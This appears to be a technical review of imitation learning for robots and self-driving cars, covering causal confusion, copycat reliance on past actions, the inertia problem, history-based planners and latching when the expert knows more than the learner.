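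To test whether the light or the pedestrian causes the braking, one could switch the light on by hand and see whether the driver brakes. In the notation of causal inference, $p(A \mid \text{light})$ is how often the driver brakes when the light is on, and $p(A \mid do(\text{light}))$ is how often the driver brakes when someone has switched it on by hand. The first is close to 1 in the recordings, while the second is no higher than the driver's usual rate of braking. Rollouts resemble this experiment because the learner's own actions control the light. The paper proves, under mild assumptions, that a model can match the expert under every such intervention only if it has identified the true causes of the expert's actions.

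"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" tested the previous action as a misleading cue in MountainCar (a weak car that must rock back and forth to climb a hill), Hopper and three Atari games. Each task had two policies with the same architecture, trained on the same demonstrations. One policy received the previous action, either as an extra number in the state or as a digit drawn on the game screen. The other received random noise instead of the number, or the unaltered screen. Both reached near-zero error on held-out demonstrations. The reward of the policy without the cue approached the expert's as the number of demonstrations grew, while the policy with the cue needed many more demonstrations to earn the same reward, or failed completely. In Pong, the policy with the digit predicted the expert's actions more accurately but played worse.

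On MountainCar, the two true causes of the expert's action carried 0.377 and 0.707 bits of information about it, and the previous action carried 0.654 bits, more than one of the true causes. Statistical tests on the recordings could not distinguish the true causes from the previous action. Given the previous state and action, each of the three variables added less than 0.03 bits, because the simulator computes the next state exactly from them. A standard test for causes would therefore have rejected all three. De Haan and colleagues instead tried out candidate policies in rollouts or questioned the expert further, and on MountainCar and Hopper they recovered policies that ignored the previous action.

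These tests supplied the previous action explicitly. A policy with memory has to infer it from past observations, and Wen and colleagues provided the evidence that networks do this. De Haan and colleagues cite an example without an artificial cue, a driving experiment by Dequan Wang and others in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A policy that also received the car's past positions scored better on held-out data than one that did not (0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better), but it needed more interventions when driving, an average of 2.94 against 1.30. It also had more collisions, 6.49 against 3.38, though the counts varied so much that the ranges overlap.

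A later experiment, in *Imitating, Fast and Slow* (Qi, Abbeel and Grover, 2022), is harder to interpret. It added the previous action to the observations of three MuJoCo robots. Plain behavioral cloning had already failed without this addition, with a reward of 127 on Hopper compared with the expert's 3570, so its reward could not fall much further. Adversarial imitation, which rewards the learner for rollouts that a second network mistakes for the expert's, fell from 3506 to 579 on Hopper when the previous action was added. De Haan and colleagues had found that adding it made no significant difference to this method. The results may disagree because Qi and colleagues treated the added action as a change between training and testing.

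### Confounding or feedback?

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, agree that policies fail in this way but dispute the causal diagnosis. The input $X$ and the action $A$ are confounded only if $p(A \mid X)$ differs from $p(A \mid do(X))$ for the input as a whole. They found no true confounders in de Haan and colleagues' experiments, because the learner could observe every relevant variable.

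In the dashboard example, the light is still on for an instant after the pedestrian leaves the road, and the driver releases the brake. The recordings include these frames, which show that the driver does not brake when the light is on and the road is clear. With unlimited data covering every situation, a sufficiently flexible network that sees both the light and the road would learn this and ignore the light. If a trained network still relies on the light, Spencer and colleagues attribute this to limited data or to a network that cannot represent the expert's policy. The remaining errors are then concentrated in a few rare frames. Feedback makes those frames common when the policy drives, because one mistaken press of the brake keeps the light on, and the light leads the policy to brake again.

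On this view, the failure is another form of distribution shift. How bad it gets depends on whether the network can represent the expert's policy and whether the demonstrations cover the states the learner will visit. Spencer and colleagues measure coverage with a number $C$, the largest ratio, over all states, of how often the learner visits a state to how often the expert does. They distinguish three regimes. As in the DAgger bounds, $\epsilon$ is the error rate, $T$ is the episode length, and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost.

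| Regime | Can the network represent the expert? | Do the demonstrations cover the learner's states? | Extra cost of plain cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | yes | not required | vanishes with enough data |
| Goldilocks | no | yes, $C$ is finite | at most $\min(TCu\epsilon,\ T^2\epsilon)$ |
| Hard | no | no | up to $T^2\epsilon$ |

The traffic-light example belongs in the Goldilocks regime. The critical input is a green light with the brake still on. It occurs in one of the driver's 500 steps and in 250 of the copying policy's, so $C = 250$. The error rate on the recording is $\epsilon = 1/500$. If each wrong action costs 1, then $u = 1$ and the bound is

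$$TCu\epsilon = 500 \times 250 \times 1 \times \tfrac{1}{500} = 250,$$

which is exactly the number of steps that the car spends waiting at the green light.

Because the recording contains the critical frame, engineers can correct for the shift without querying the expert again. They can run the policy in a simulator, measure how often it meets each input, and weight the recorded frames to match. The frame at step 251 then counts 250 times, and copying has a higher loss than reading the light. This is impossible in the hard regime, because reweighting cannot add states that are missing from the demonstrations. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) also finds that coverage matters, proving that plain cloning has limited compounding error if the expert acts smoothly, keeps the system stable and produces sufficiently varied trajectories.

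Spencer and colleagues also tested the effect of the previous action by cloning experts from 25 demonstrations per task, with and without that action in the input. It made almost no difference on five of seven control tasks. On MountainCar, for example, the clone scored −105.4 with the previous action and −107.8 without it. Including the previous action coincided with a fall in average reward from 5349 to 4451 on Walker2d and from 3353 to 2919 on Ant, but the runs varied widely on both. Part of the earlier effect may therefore have come from too little data or weak optimisation. However, the learners had access to the full state, so memory could not give them any more information about it.

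Spencer and colleagues point out that controllers often need to know the previous action to act smoothly, so it is not always a false cue.

### Telling the two accounts apart

A good way to test between the two accounts is to leave the cue in and keep adding varied demonstrations and network capacity. If the trouble comes only from feedback and a shortage of informative frames, the gap between policies with and without the cue should close, as it did on some of de Haan and colleagues' tasks. The gap should remain if something hidden from the learner influences both the expert's action and the learner's input. Spencer and colleagues accept that such a hidden confounder would cause poor performance even with infinite data. Replacing the cue with noise would not distinguish the two accounts, because both predict that the policy relies on the cue and so would change its behaviour.

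A second test removes the feedback by limiting the episode to one step, so the learner's actions cannot affect its input. If the starting conditions match those in the demonstrations, there is no shift to correct, and reweighting the data changes nothing. If the corridor task of Weihs and colleagues ended after one step, the clone would still choose that step at random, because it lacks information that the expert had.

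Hidden influences of this kind have hindered learning algorithms in practice. *Causal confounds in sequential decision making* (Swamy, 2022) gives the examples of noise that is correlated over time in autonomous helicopters and contexts that the learner cannot observe in self-driving cars. *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) treats hidden influences as a separate problem from causal confusion, which concerns misleading cues that the learner can observe. In its simulation of a recommender system, the expert had information that the learner lacked. The learner reached the best possible score as long as the hidden information had the same distribution in training and testing, but its score fell as the two distributions became more different.

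*Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) includes tasks in which both problems appear. In one, a four-legged robot walks through a maze. The expert observes which way its body is facing, but the learner has only a compass for this, and a hidden wind affects both the compass and the robot's movement. In the demonstrations, the compass reading predicts the expert's turns. In the rollouts, the wind is different, and policies trained with the compass by ordinary imitation methods almost never reach the goal. A clone trained without the compass achieved 88.9% of the expert's success rate in a medium maze, where a successful run takes about 300 steps, and 71.2% in a large one, where it takes about 700.

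Removing the confounded input therefore prevented the near-total failure. The remaining loss grew with the length of the route, as expected from ordinary compounding errors, and the robot drifted away from the demonstrated path in the large maze. The task included the change of wind by design, so the result shows that the two problems can be separated but not how often each occurs in practice.

Sobol Mark and colleagues mention causal confusion and distribution shift together when they explain why robot policies so often leave history out. A policy that uses past observations can easily both copy the previous action and lack information the expert had, as the MuJoCo clones of Wen and colleagues did. Their two frames revealed the previous action, which made copying possible, and roughly revealed the missing velocities, but did not include the external forces, which the expert could observe.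 More demonstrations might have reduced the copying, but could not have supplied those forces. Spencer and colleagues got good results with plain cloning, but they ran no experiments of their own on partially observed tasks, so their results do not show how much of the gap between the clones and the expert more data would have closed.

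## Driving: speed and past motion as a record of past actions

A driving policy can copy the driver's previous action even if it receives only one camera frame. All it needs is the car's current speed, which is the running total of past acceleration and braking:

$$v_t = v_0 + \sum_{i=0}^{t-1} a_i\,\Delta t.$$

Here $a_i$ is the car's acceleration at step $i$, negative when it brakes, and $\Delta t$ is the time between steps. The total does not show when the driver pressed each pedal, but it often indicates which one the driver pressed last. That was probably the brake if the car is standing, and the throttle if it is cruising at 35 km/h. So a nominally memoryless policy with a speed input still has a small memory, which it can misuse just as it could misuse a stack of frames.

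Engineers can't simply remove speed from the policy's inputs, because the policy needs it to determine how hard to brake or accelerate. The single-frame policy that Wen and colleagues tested in 2021 drove far worse without it.

### Extrapolating the trail

The car's recent path is a more detailed record of past actions than its speed. *ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018) describes a driving policy from the self-driving company Waymo that receives a top-down drawing of the road. The drawing shows other vehicles as boxes and the car's own past positions as a trail of dots. Evenly spaced dots mean a steady speed, and narrowing gaps mean the driver is braking.

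The policy learned from 30 million examples, about 60 days of continuous driving. The researchers noticed that a network could "cheat" by extending the trail of the car's past motion. For example, it may learn to stop at a stop sign only when the trail already shows the car slowing down. In a rollout, the trail comes from the policy's own driving, so the car never starts to slow down and passes the sign.

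Their remedy was past-motion dropout, which erased the trail of past positions from a random half of the training examples and left only the car's current position. Suppose a driver brakes for four seconds and the recording has five examples per second. Only the first of the 20 braking examples has a trail that doesn't yet show any braking, so extrapolating from the trail fails on 5% of them. With dropout, extrapolation also fails wherever the trail is missing, which raises the failure rate to just over half. Learning to respond to stop signs then reduces the training error much more than it would without dropout.

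Even with dropout, a network could read the signs only when the car's past motion is missing from the input and extrapolate when it is present, as it always is on the road. The method relies on the network applying what it learns from examples without past motion to examples with it. This is plausible because both kinds of example pass through the same layers, but the training loss does not require it.

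In another early report of the same problem, Dequan Wang and others found that past positions improved prediction but not driving in Grand Theft Auto V.

### The inertia problem

In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) gave the best-known account of a failure that the speed input can cause, which they called the inertia problem. When a car in the training data is stopped, for example at a red light, it nearly always stays stopped in the next frame. The policy learns to associate low speed with no acceleration, so it stops too often and has trouble starting again.

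The imbalance is the same as in the traffic-light example. With ten recorded steps per second, a 30-second wait contributes 300 frames of a stationary car, and the driver presses the throttle in perhaps one of them. Here, though, the policy went wrong without past frames. It received only a single image, the current speed and a navigation command such as "turn left at the next junction".

The demonstrations came from a program that could read the exact state of the CARLA simulator. The researchers trained policies on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of its driving, all from one town. They tested the policies in closed loop in that town and in a second one. The tests covered familiar and new weather, and empty streets, regular traffic and dense traffic. They counted an episode as an inertia failure if the car stood still without any attempt to use the throttle for at least the last eight seconds before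 time ran out.

The share of episodes lost to inertia grew with the amount of training data. The closest exact figures are for timeouts, which in this benchmark happened mainly because the car stopped and never started again. In the new town with new weather and empty streets, increasing the training data from 10 to 100 hours raised timeouts from 4% to 42% of episodes and cut successes from 91% to 55%. In regular traffic, timeouts rose from 6% to 28%.

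In the new town with familiar weather, timeouts on empty streets instead fell from 13% to 8%, and in the training town they changed by less than three percentage points in every condition. The harm was therefore greatest where the images were least familiar, possibly because the policy relies more on speed when it cannot interpret the image well. In the new town with new weather, the share of lights that the policy crossed on red rose from 64% to 78%, so stopping for more red lights does not explain the extra waiting.

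Codevilla and colleagues suggest that more data made the policy worse because most of the additional driving repeats a few common behaviours, so the variety of the data grows more slowly than its volume. De Haan and colleagues treat misleading cues as a causal problem, while Spencer and colleagues attribute them to a shortage of informative data. The experiment shows only that more hours of similar driving are not enough, since all 100 hours came from the same small town, with 2.9 km of roads. It does not refute Spencer and colleagues' argument, which concerns data that cover more of the situations the learner will meet.

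The results also depended heavily on the random seed. Of two policies trained with the same data and settings but different seeds, one hit other vehicles more often, and the other tended to stop even when there was no hazard.

### Predicting speed from the image

The same researchers proposed a remedy that keeps the speed input. The network turns the image into a list of features. One branch combines these features with the measured speed and outputs the steering, throttle and brake. A second branch predicts the car's speed from the image features alone, and the training loss includes its error.

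The second branch makes the features include visual evidence of how fast the expert drives in a given place. The expert program drove at about 35 km/h on straight roads and 15 km/h in turns, and it stopped at red lights, so free space, bends and traffic lights help predict speed. The control branch can then use these cues too, so it need not depend as much on the speed reading.

In the new town with new weather, the extra branch raised the success rate from 66% to 90% on empty streets and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic. In regular traffic it made almost no difference (54% and 56%). The researchers still saw inertia and did not consider the problem solved.

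Later studies measured inertia directly. *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (Samsami, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2021) compared its method with two existing planners. *Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Cultrera, Becattini and colleagues, 2023) compared a two-stage policy with a single-stage version of it. Both studies ran closed-loop tests in CARLA. The table gives the percentage of episodes that ended in inertia.

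| Study | Time at a standstill that counts | Test | Comparison policies | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsami and colleagues | 15 seconds | Training town | 40 and 42 | 6 |
| | | New town | 30 and 43 | 7 |
| Cultrera and colleagues | 8 seconds | Training town and weather, empty | 17 | 1 |
| | | Training town and weather, dense traffic | 16 | 6 |
| | | New weather, empty | 40 | 8 |
| | | New weather, dense traffic | 22 | 4 |

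The two studies used different cut-off times and tasks, so the rows can be compared only within each study. Even so, inertia was a common failure in policies that had no specific remedy for it.

Samsami and colleagues use a separate module to choose the speed. It compresses a drawing of the surrounding vehicles into 128 numbers and uses a Granger causality test to keep only those whose past values help predict the expert's future speed. Two numbers passed, both related to the vehicles in front and behind. The module predicts the next speed from the last three values of each, and a controller then applies the throttle or brake to reach it.

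The causal selection probably did little to reduce inertia. A version that used all 128 numbers had less inertia in the training town (4% against 6%), though more collisions (18% against 14%). The reduction more likely comes from the speed module, which uses information about other vehicles but not the car's own speed. Granger causality would also be a poor way to filter out the shortcut of relying on past speed, since few things predict a car's future speed better.

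A car can also achieve a low inertia rate by driving recklessly. One car in the study followed its planned path at constant speed and never got stuck, but it collided in 71% of episodes. Samsami and colleagues therefore added the inertia and collision rates together. Their method's total was 20% in the training town, compared with 65% and 77% for the two existing planners.

Cultrera and colleagues took the opposite approach and gave the policy more information about its own past. Its input was a single image, the speed, and the previous steering, throttle and brake commands. The first stage predicted whether the car should stop for a traffic light, a pedestrian or another vehicle, and the second used this prediction to choose the controls. The simulator supplied labels for why the expert stopped, and ordinary recordings of human drivers don't include these labels.

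Replacing the car's state with random numbers lowered this policy's success rate from 90% to 50% in regular traffic in the training conditions. The record of past actions was therefore useful once the policy had also learned the reasons for stopping. The researchers also added random noise to the recorded speed and commands during training, so that the policy would see a wider range of combinations. The noise raised success on empty streets in the new town with new weather from 72% to 84%. It also made open-loop prediction error a better guide to driving success, strengthening the correlation between them from −0.64 to −0.92.

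A car can stay stuck for reasons other than inertia. The researchers examined 50 episodes in which the improved policy still failed to leave a traffic light, and compared the part of the image it attended to most with similar patches from the training data. In 56% of the cases where the car was stuck at a green light, the closest matches contained a red light. These cars may have been waiting because the network misread the signal. A rule based only on time at a standstill counts such misreadings as inertia too, although the right remedy for them is better vision.

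### Planning without looking at the road

The same shortcut can make an open-loop test misleadingly easy. In the test on nuScenes, a widely used collection of 1,000 recorded driving scenes, a planner predicts the car's path over the next few seconds and is scored by how far that prediction is from the human driver's path. *DriveE2E* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a planner called AD-MLP did well on this test using only the car's own past state, with no images of the road or other vehicles.

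For example, suppose a planner assumes that the car will continue at its current 10 m/s. If the driver accelerates gently, at 0.1 m/s², the prediction is off by $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.1 \times 3^2 = 0.45$ metres after three seconds. If the driver brakes at 3 m/s² for a pedestrian, it is off by 13.5 metres. When the driver is accelerating gently in 95% of the test moments and braking in 5%, the average error is only 1.1 metres, even though the planner would never brake for a pedestrian. If braking makes up 30% of the moments, the average rises to 4.4 metres.

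Each new input from the recording also corrects the planner, because it reflects the human driver's motion. Once the driver begins to brake, the next input shows a slower car, and the planner can continue slowing down without having initiated the braking.

Yu and colleagues tested this type of planner both ways. They rebuilt 15 Beijing intersections in CARLA and reproduced 800 traffic scenes that roadside cameras had recorded at those intersections. They trained AD-MLP and several camera-based planners on half of the scenes.

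| Planner | Average path error, open loop (metres) | Scenes completed, closed loop (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AD-MLP (own state only) | 8.36 | 1 |
| VAD (cameras) | 0.89 | 35 |
| MomAD (cameras and past plans) | 0.98 | 30 |
| UniAD (cameras) | 1.08 | 47 |

AD-MLP failed in both tests. Yu and colleagues attribute the contrast with nuScenes to the wider range of behaviour at busy intersections, and conclude that open-loop tests are still informative when the scenes are varied enough. The calculation above supports part of this explanation, but the wider range of behaviour can't account for the size of the error. AD-MLP was already 4.98 metres off after one second. A planner that assumed constant speed would miss by that much only if the driver braked or swerved at about 10 m/s², close to the limit of what tyres can do. AD-MLP seems to have failed even to continue the car's present motion, so the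 result is weak evidence about how well successful extrapolation would work at these intersections.

The closed-loop result also slightly understates how well all four planners drive, because the other vehicles follow their recorded paths and don't react to the car. The camera-based planners give a better comparison of the two kinds of test. Of these, VAD had the lowest path error, but UniAD completed more scenes.

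### Longer memory in recent planners

Recent planners make use of history instead of only trying to remove it. Three studies from 2025 and 2026 varied how much of the past a planner could use. *LADY* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2025) summarised past camera and laser-scanner data in a recurrent state of fixed size. *MomADv2* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) and *Not All History Helps* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) instead stored the planner's own earlier plans. The planner in *Not All History Helps* is called StableDrive.

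Much of their evidence comes from the NAVSIM benchmark. Its score for a plan is

$$\text{score} = NC \times DAC \times \frac{5\,TTC + 5\,EP + 2\,C}{12},$$

where $NC$ measures the avoidance of at-fault collisions, $DAC$ staying on the drivable area, $TTC$ keeping a safe time to collision, $EP$ progress and $C$ comfort. Huang and colleagues call this test open-loop, while the other two studies call it closed-loop. NAVSIM simulates the planned path, but the planner never receives the images that its own driving would produce. For the purpose of detecting copying, the test is therefore open-loop.

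| Planner | Test and measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | NAVSIM score, open-loop | one frame 88.1, several frames 89.3 |
| LADY | NAVSIM score, open-loop | 1 frame 86.8, 10 frames 90.6, 20 frames 90.9 |
| LADY | Bench2Drive driving score, closed-loop | 1 frame 50.1, 10 frames 57.5, unlimited history 65.1 |
| MomADv2 | nuScenes collision rate, open-loop | no memory 0.92%, unfiltered 1.01%, selected 0.76% |
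| MomADv2 | NAVSIM score, open-loop | 1 past plan 88.2, 4 plans 89.9, 8 plans 87.7 |
| StableDrive, memory component only | nuScenes collision rate, open-loop | unfiltered 0.85%, selected 0.70% |
| StableDrive, full system | nuScenes collision rate, open-loop | 1 past plan 0.66%, 2 plans 0.83%, 4 plans 0.87% |

The first row comes from Huang and colleagues, who extended an existing planner, DiffusionDrive, to use several frames. With more history, its score rose by 1.2 points, but its plans became slightly less safe. Progress rose from 82.2 to 86.1, while the collision score fell from 98.2 to 97.5 and the time-to-collision score from 94.7 to 93.2.

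LADY improved on all of these measures as its history grew. Its single-frame score on NAVSIM probably exaggerates the benefit of a longer history, because it comes from a network trained on ten frames, with zeros in place of the missing nine. DiffusionDrive, which was built for one frame, scored higher than LADY when both used a single frame.

LADY's closed-loop results are the best evidence here that a long history can help a car drive. On Bench2Drive, a set of 220 routes in CARLA, its success rate rose from 15% with one frame to 26% with ten and 33% with an unlimited history. The improvement was largest in overtaking, which requires tracking other vehicles over time, where the score rose from 4% to 56%. The score for traffic signs rose only from 24% to 29%. The unlimited-history version also drove less smoothly than the ten-frame version, with a comfort score of 12 compared with 36.

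Two features of LADY's training may have discouraged copying, although the study did not isolate their effects. Like ChauffeurNet's dropout, the training randomly removes either the scene features or the car's own state. On NAVSIM, LADY also learns to rate its candidate paths by the benchmark's rules, so it does not learn only by imitation. A path that continues straight into another vehicle gets a low rating even if it closely matches the car's past motion.

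Stored plans need more care than stored images because they contain the planner's earlier assumptions, which may be wrong or out of date. MomADv2 lets an old plan influence the new one only if the navigation command is unchanged and both plans come from the same continuous drive. It then gives more weight to recent plans and to those that resemble the current candidates. Memory without this filter led to a slightly higher collision rate than no memory, and adding the filter brought the rate below both. The differences are fractions of a percentage point, and the study does not report how much the results vary between training runs.

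StableDrive learns how strongly the previous plan should influence the current one. Its designers were concerned about moments when a car brakes, stops or restarts, because the previous plan then describes a motion that should end. Compared with a predecessor that did not filter its memory, StableDrive had fewer collisions, but its average path error was slightly higher, at 1.31 metres rather than 1.26. On 189 test moments chosen for such changes of motion, the collision rate fell from 3.1% to 2.0%. A single collision changes the rate at a given time horizon by about half a percentage point, so this is only tentative evidence that the filter helps where continuing the old motion would do most harm. The study did not include a version without memory, so it cannot show whether using filtered past plans is better than using none.

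The best length of history differed widely between these systems. LADY continued to improve up to about 15 frames on NAVSIM, MomADv2 did best with four past plans, and StableDrive with one. This may be partly because an old plan keeps any mistake that went into it, while an old image is still a correct record of what the camera captured. There is less closed-loop evidence that storing plans helps. MomADv2 achieved a Bench2Drive driving score of 52.3, compared with 47.9 for its predecessor, but it also added a component that corrects the planned path, so the gain cannot be attributed to better memory alone.

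## When the expert knows more than the learner: mistaking one's own actions for evidence

Drivers who have heard a forecast of ice slow down even where the road looks dry. Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues (2022) use this example in *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* to describe a failure that depends on memory. In the recordings, a fast car usually means that its driver didn't know of any ice, so a history-conditioned policy can predict the driver's next action better if it uses the car's past speed. In a rollout, the policy's own actions determine that speed, and the policy has no access to the forecast. If it starts fast, its history looks like that of a driver who knew the road was clear, and it keeps going fast.

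This looks like the copycat problem, but in the traffic light example the policy could see the light. The ice is invisible, so the policy needs its history to find out about it. Some of that history, such as slipping tyres, is real evidence of ice. In the recordings, the driver's past actions are evidence too, because the driver knew about the ice. In a rollout, the policy's own actions take their place, and the policy chose them without that knowledge. Policies that mistake their own actions for evidence tend to repeat an early guess, which is called latching.

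### Two ways to read the same history

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) calls the underlying error self-delusion and illustrates it with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on recordings of this expert correctly predicts that the expert will open each box with probability 1/2 and then find the prize. If the model chooses a box itself, it has to pick at random. It still predicts a prize with certainty, because a prize followed every choice in the recordings, but the true chance is 1/2.

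The same reasoning extends to longer episodes. Let $c$ be a hidden fact that the expert knows and that stays the same throughout an episode. The history at step $t$ is $h_t = (s_1, a_1, \dots, s_t)$. The expert takes action $a_i$ with probability $\pi^E(a_i \mid s_i, c)$, and the environment moves to the next state with probability $\mathcal{T}(s_{i+1} \mid s_i, a_i, c)$. By Bayes' rule, the probability of each possible $c$ is proportional to its initial probability multiplied by the probability of the history if that $c$ is true. For a history that the expert produced, this gives

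$$p_{\text{cond}}(c \mid h_t) \propto p(c) \prod_{i=1}^{t-1} \pi^E(a_i \mid s_i, c)\, \mathcal{T}(s_{i+1} \mid s_i, a_i, c).$$

When the learner produced the history, its own policy $\pi(a_i \mid h_i)$ replaces the expert's. The learner chose each action without knowing $c$, so this factor is the same for every $c$ and cancels out:

$$p_{\text{int}}(c \mid h_t) \propto p(c) \prod_{i=1}^{t-1} \mathcal{T}(s_{i+1} \mid s_i, a_i, c).$$

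Vuorio and colleagues call the policies based on these two formulas conditional and interventional. The interventional version treats past actions like the dashboard light that someone switches on by hand. The results of an action are evidence about $c$, but the choice of action is not. Both policies average the expert's behaviour over the possible values of $c$:

$$\pi(a_t \mid h_t) = \sum_c p(c \mid h_t)\, \pi^E(a_t \mid s_t, c).$$

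Behavioural cloning with the full history learns the conditional policy, because that policy best predicts the expert's next action in the recordings. Ortega and colleagues point out that neither more data nor a more flexible network removes this bias.

### What one failed pull does

*Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) studies the problem in a bandit, a game in which a player repeatedly chooses one of several arms to pull. In each episode, one of five arms is correct, and only the expert knows which. Each pull returns positive or negative feedback, which is sometimes wrong.

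Suppose the expert pulls a wrong arm 10% of the time and the feedback is wrong 40% of the time. The expert then pulls the correct arm with probability 0.9 and each of the others with probability 0.025. A learner that knows nothing yet pulls arm 3 at random and gets negative feedback. The conditional posterior (the updated probabilities that include past actions as evidence) weighs the arms as follows:

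- Arm 3 is correct: $0.9 \times 0.4 = 0.36$.
- Any one other arm is correct: $0.025 \times 0.6 = 0.015$.

This favours arm 3 over each other arm by $36 \times \tfrac{2}{3} = 24$ to 1. With four other arms, the probability that arm 3 is correct is $24/28 = 0.86$, up from 0.20 at the start. The interventional posterior leaves out the factor of 36, so arm 3 has a weight of 0.4 and each other arm has a weight of 0.6. The same bad result then lowers the probability from 0.20 to $0.4/2.8 = 0.14$.

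The conditional policy therefore pulls arm 3 again with probability 0.775, compared with 0.15 for the interventional policy. If the pulls of arm 3 keep failing, the probabilities diverge further:

| Failed pulls of arm 3 | Conditional probability that arm 3 is correct | Interventional probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.993 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.9997 | 0.07 |

Feedback can hardly correct this. The learner would need nine more negative results than positive ones to outweigh a single factor of 36, and every further pull of arm 3 adds another factor of 36. So the learner usually stays with its first guess, which is right in one episode out of five.

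Ortega and colleagues published the actions from a milder version of the game. The expert pulled the best arm only 60% of the time. That arm paid out on 75% of pulls, and the others on 25%. Under the conditional policy, a failed pull still doubled the odds in favour of the pulled arm. In the last five rounds of three 20-round runs, the conditional policy pulled the best arm 5 times out of 15, all in the same run, while the interventional policy pulled it 14 times out of 15. In one run, the conditional policy pulled the same wrong arm in 19 of the 20 rounds. These results match what the formulas predict, though three runs are only an illustration.

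### Why a small change can cause latching

Swamy and colleagues simulated both policies for 2,000 steps, averaging over 100 trials, while varying the expert's error rate and the feedback's error rate. They computed the policies directly from the formulas instead of training networks, so neither a shortage of data nor poor optimisation can explain the results. The interventional policy matched the expert at every setting except a feedback error of exactly 0.5, where the feedback carries no information. The conditional policy matched the expert at some settings and failed at others, and a slight change in either error rate could change the outcome. In one failing case, it still performed at chance level, 1 in 5, after 2,000 steps.

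The bandit calculation helps explain why the change is so abrupt. With expert error $\epsilon_{\text{exp}}$ and feedback error $\epsilon_{\text{obs}}$, a failed pull multiplies the conditional odds of the pulled arm over any other arm by

$$\frac{4(1-\epsilon_{\text{exp}})}{\epsilon_{\text{exp}}} \times \frac{\epsilon_{\text{obs}}}{1-\epsilon_{\text{obs}}}.$$

If this number is below 1, failures count against the arm and the learner eventually tries another, but if it is above 1, even a failure counts in the arm's favour. The table gives the feedback error at which the number equals 1.

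| Expert error | Factor for pulling the arm | Feedback error at the tipping point |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 36 | 2.7% |
| 0.2 | 16 | 5.9% |
| 0.4 | 6 | 14.3% |
| 0.6 | 2.7 | 27.3% |

The simulations added extra random pulls, so their boundary may not fall exactly at these values. But the calculation agrees with one of their odder results, that the conditional policy works over a wider range of feedback errors when the expert makes more mistakes. A careless expert's actions reveal less about the correct arm, so the learner is misled less when it mistakes its own actions for evidence.

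Beyond the bandit example, Vuorio and colleagues expect the worst delusions when the expert acts deterministically in an unpredictable environment, or when the hidden fact always affects the expert but only sometimes affects what happens next. The icy road is an example of the second case, because a cautious driver slows down everywhere but the tyres slip only in places. Ortega and colleagues note that the delusions can be negligible when observations quickly reveal the hidden fact. For example, a robot that can identify its task from the camera image has little need to infer it from its past actions.

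### Learning from one's own histories

DAgger supplies the missing information by having the expert label the states that the learner reaches. In the recordings, the expert follows the history "arm 3, negative feedback" with another pull of arm 3 in 77.5% of cases. When the learner produces that history by guessing, an expert who knows the correct arm recommends arm 3 in only 15% of cases. A network trained on these labels learns the interventional policy without calculating a posterior.

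The example also meets Spencer and colleagues' strict definition of confounding, because the right prediction for an input depends on who produced it. Their remedy for the traffic-light example was to give more weight to rare frames in the recordings. That would not work here, because it changes how much each recorded history counts but not the action that follows it.

Swamy and colleagues also trained networks to control two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Ant, which had to run at a target speed that changed from episode to episode. The expert knew the target, but the HalfCheetah learner could observe only whether it was running above or below that speed. The Ant learner received no information about the target for the first 200 steps and then received its exact value. Some learners received only the current state, while others were recurrent networks that received the last five states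 and the last four actions.

The experts earned average returns of 560 on HalfCheetah and 300 on Ant. Over four training runs, adding history to behavioural cloning lowered its return on both robots. Adding history to DAgger did not sharply lower its return. Given enough time, DAgger with history predicted the expert's actions in its own rollouts more accurately than DAgger without history.

Ant shows the mechanism most clearly. Before step 200, an expert's recent movements reveal the target, but the learner's do not. DAgger's advantage over cloning may come partly from extra data, because both started with 25 demonstrations and DAgger then collected another 180 labelled rollouts on HalfCheetah and up to 225 on Ant. The fall in cloning's return when the policy was given history is better evidence than this comparison, because the cloned policies with and without history learned from the same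 demonstrations.

### The guarantee for on-policy imitation

Even an ideal learner has to guess at first, so it cannot match the expert from the first step. Swamy and colleagues therefore compare average rewards over a long episode. If $J_T$ is the total expected reward over $T$ steps, the average gap is

$$\text{gap}(T) = \frac{J_T(\pi^E) - J_T(\pi)}{T}.$$

For on-policy imitation with expert labels, they prove that this gap is eventually at most $H\epsilon_{\text{on}}$. Here $\epsilon_{\text{on}}$ is the error that remains late in the learner's own rollouts, and $H$, like $u$ in the DAgger bound, limits the cost of one mistake. The gap vanishes under two main conditions:

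1. The history eventually identifies the hidden fact well enough for some available policy to act as the expert would.
2. The expert can repair early mistakes at a limited cost.

The bandit meets both conditions as long as the feedback is informative and the learner keeps occasionally trying other arms. A wrong pull loses one step's reward and leaves every arm available. A similar guarantee holds for methods that run the learner and compare its behaviour with the expert's, without asking the expert for labels.

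The bound for behavioural cloning instead adds up the errors from every step. This sum can be large even if the error at each step shrinks to zero. Suppose a robot walks along a cliff and steps off at step $t$ with probability $1/(t+1)$. The risk at step 99 is only 1%, but the robot also has only a 1% chance of surviving all 99 steps. Swamy and colleagues use a cliff of this kind to prove that the bound for cloning can be tight. On-policy training is not guaranteed to succeed on the cliff, though, because the robot cannot recover from a fall. The bandit is the better comparison because its mistakes are recoverable, and the interventional policy succeeds while the conditional policy can fail.

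A learner generally can't learn the interventional policy from recordings alone. Ortega and colleagues imagine a learner that replays a recorded episode and chooses a different action from the expert's. The recording doesn't show what would have happened next. Switching to another recording that contains the chosen action doesn't help, because the hidden fact may be different there.

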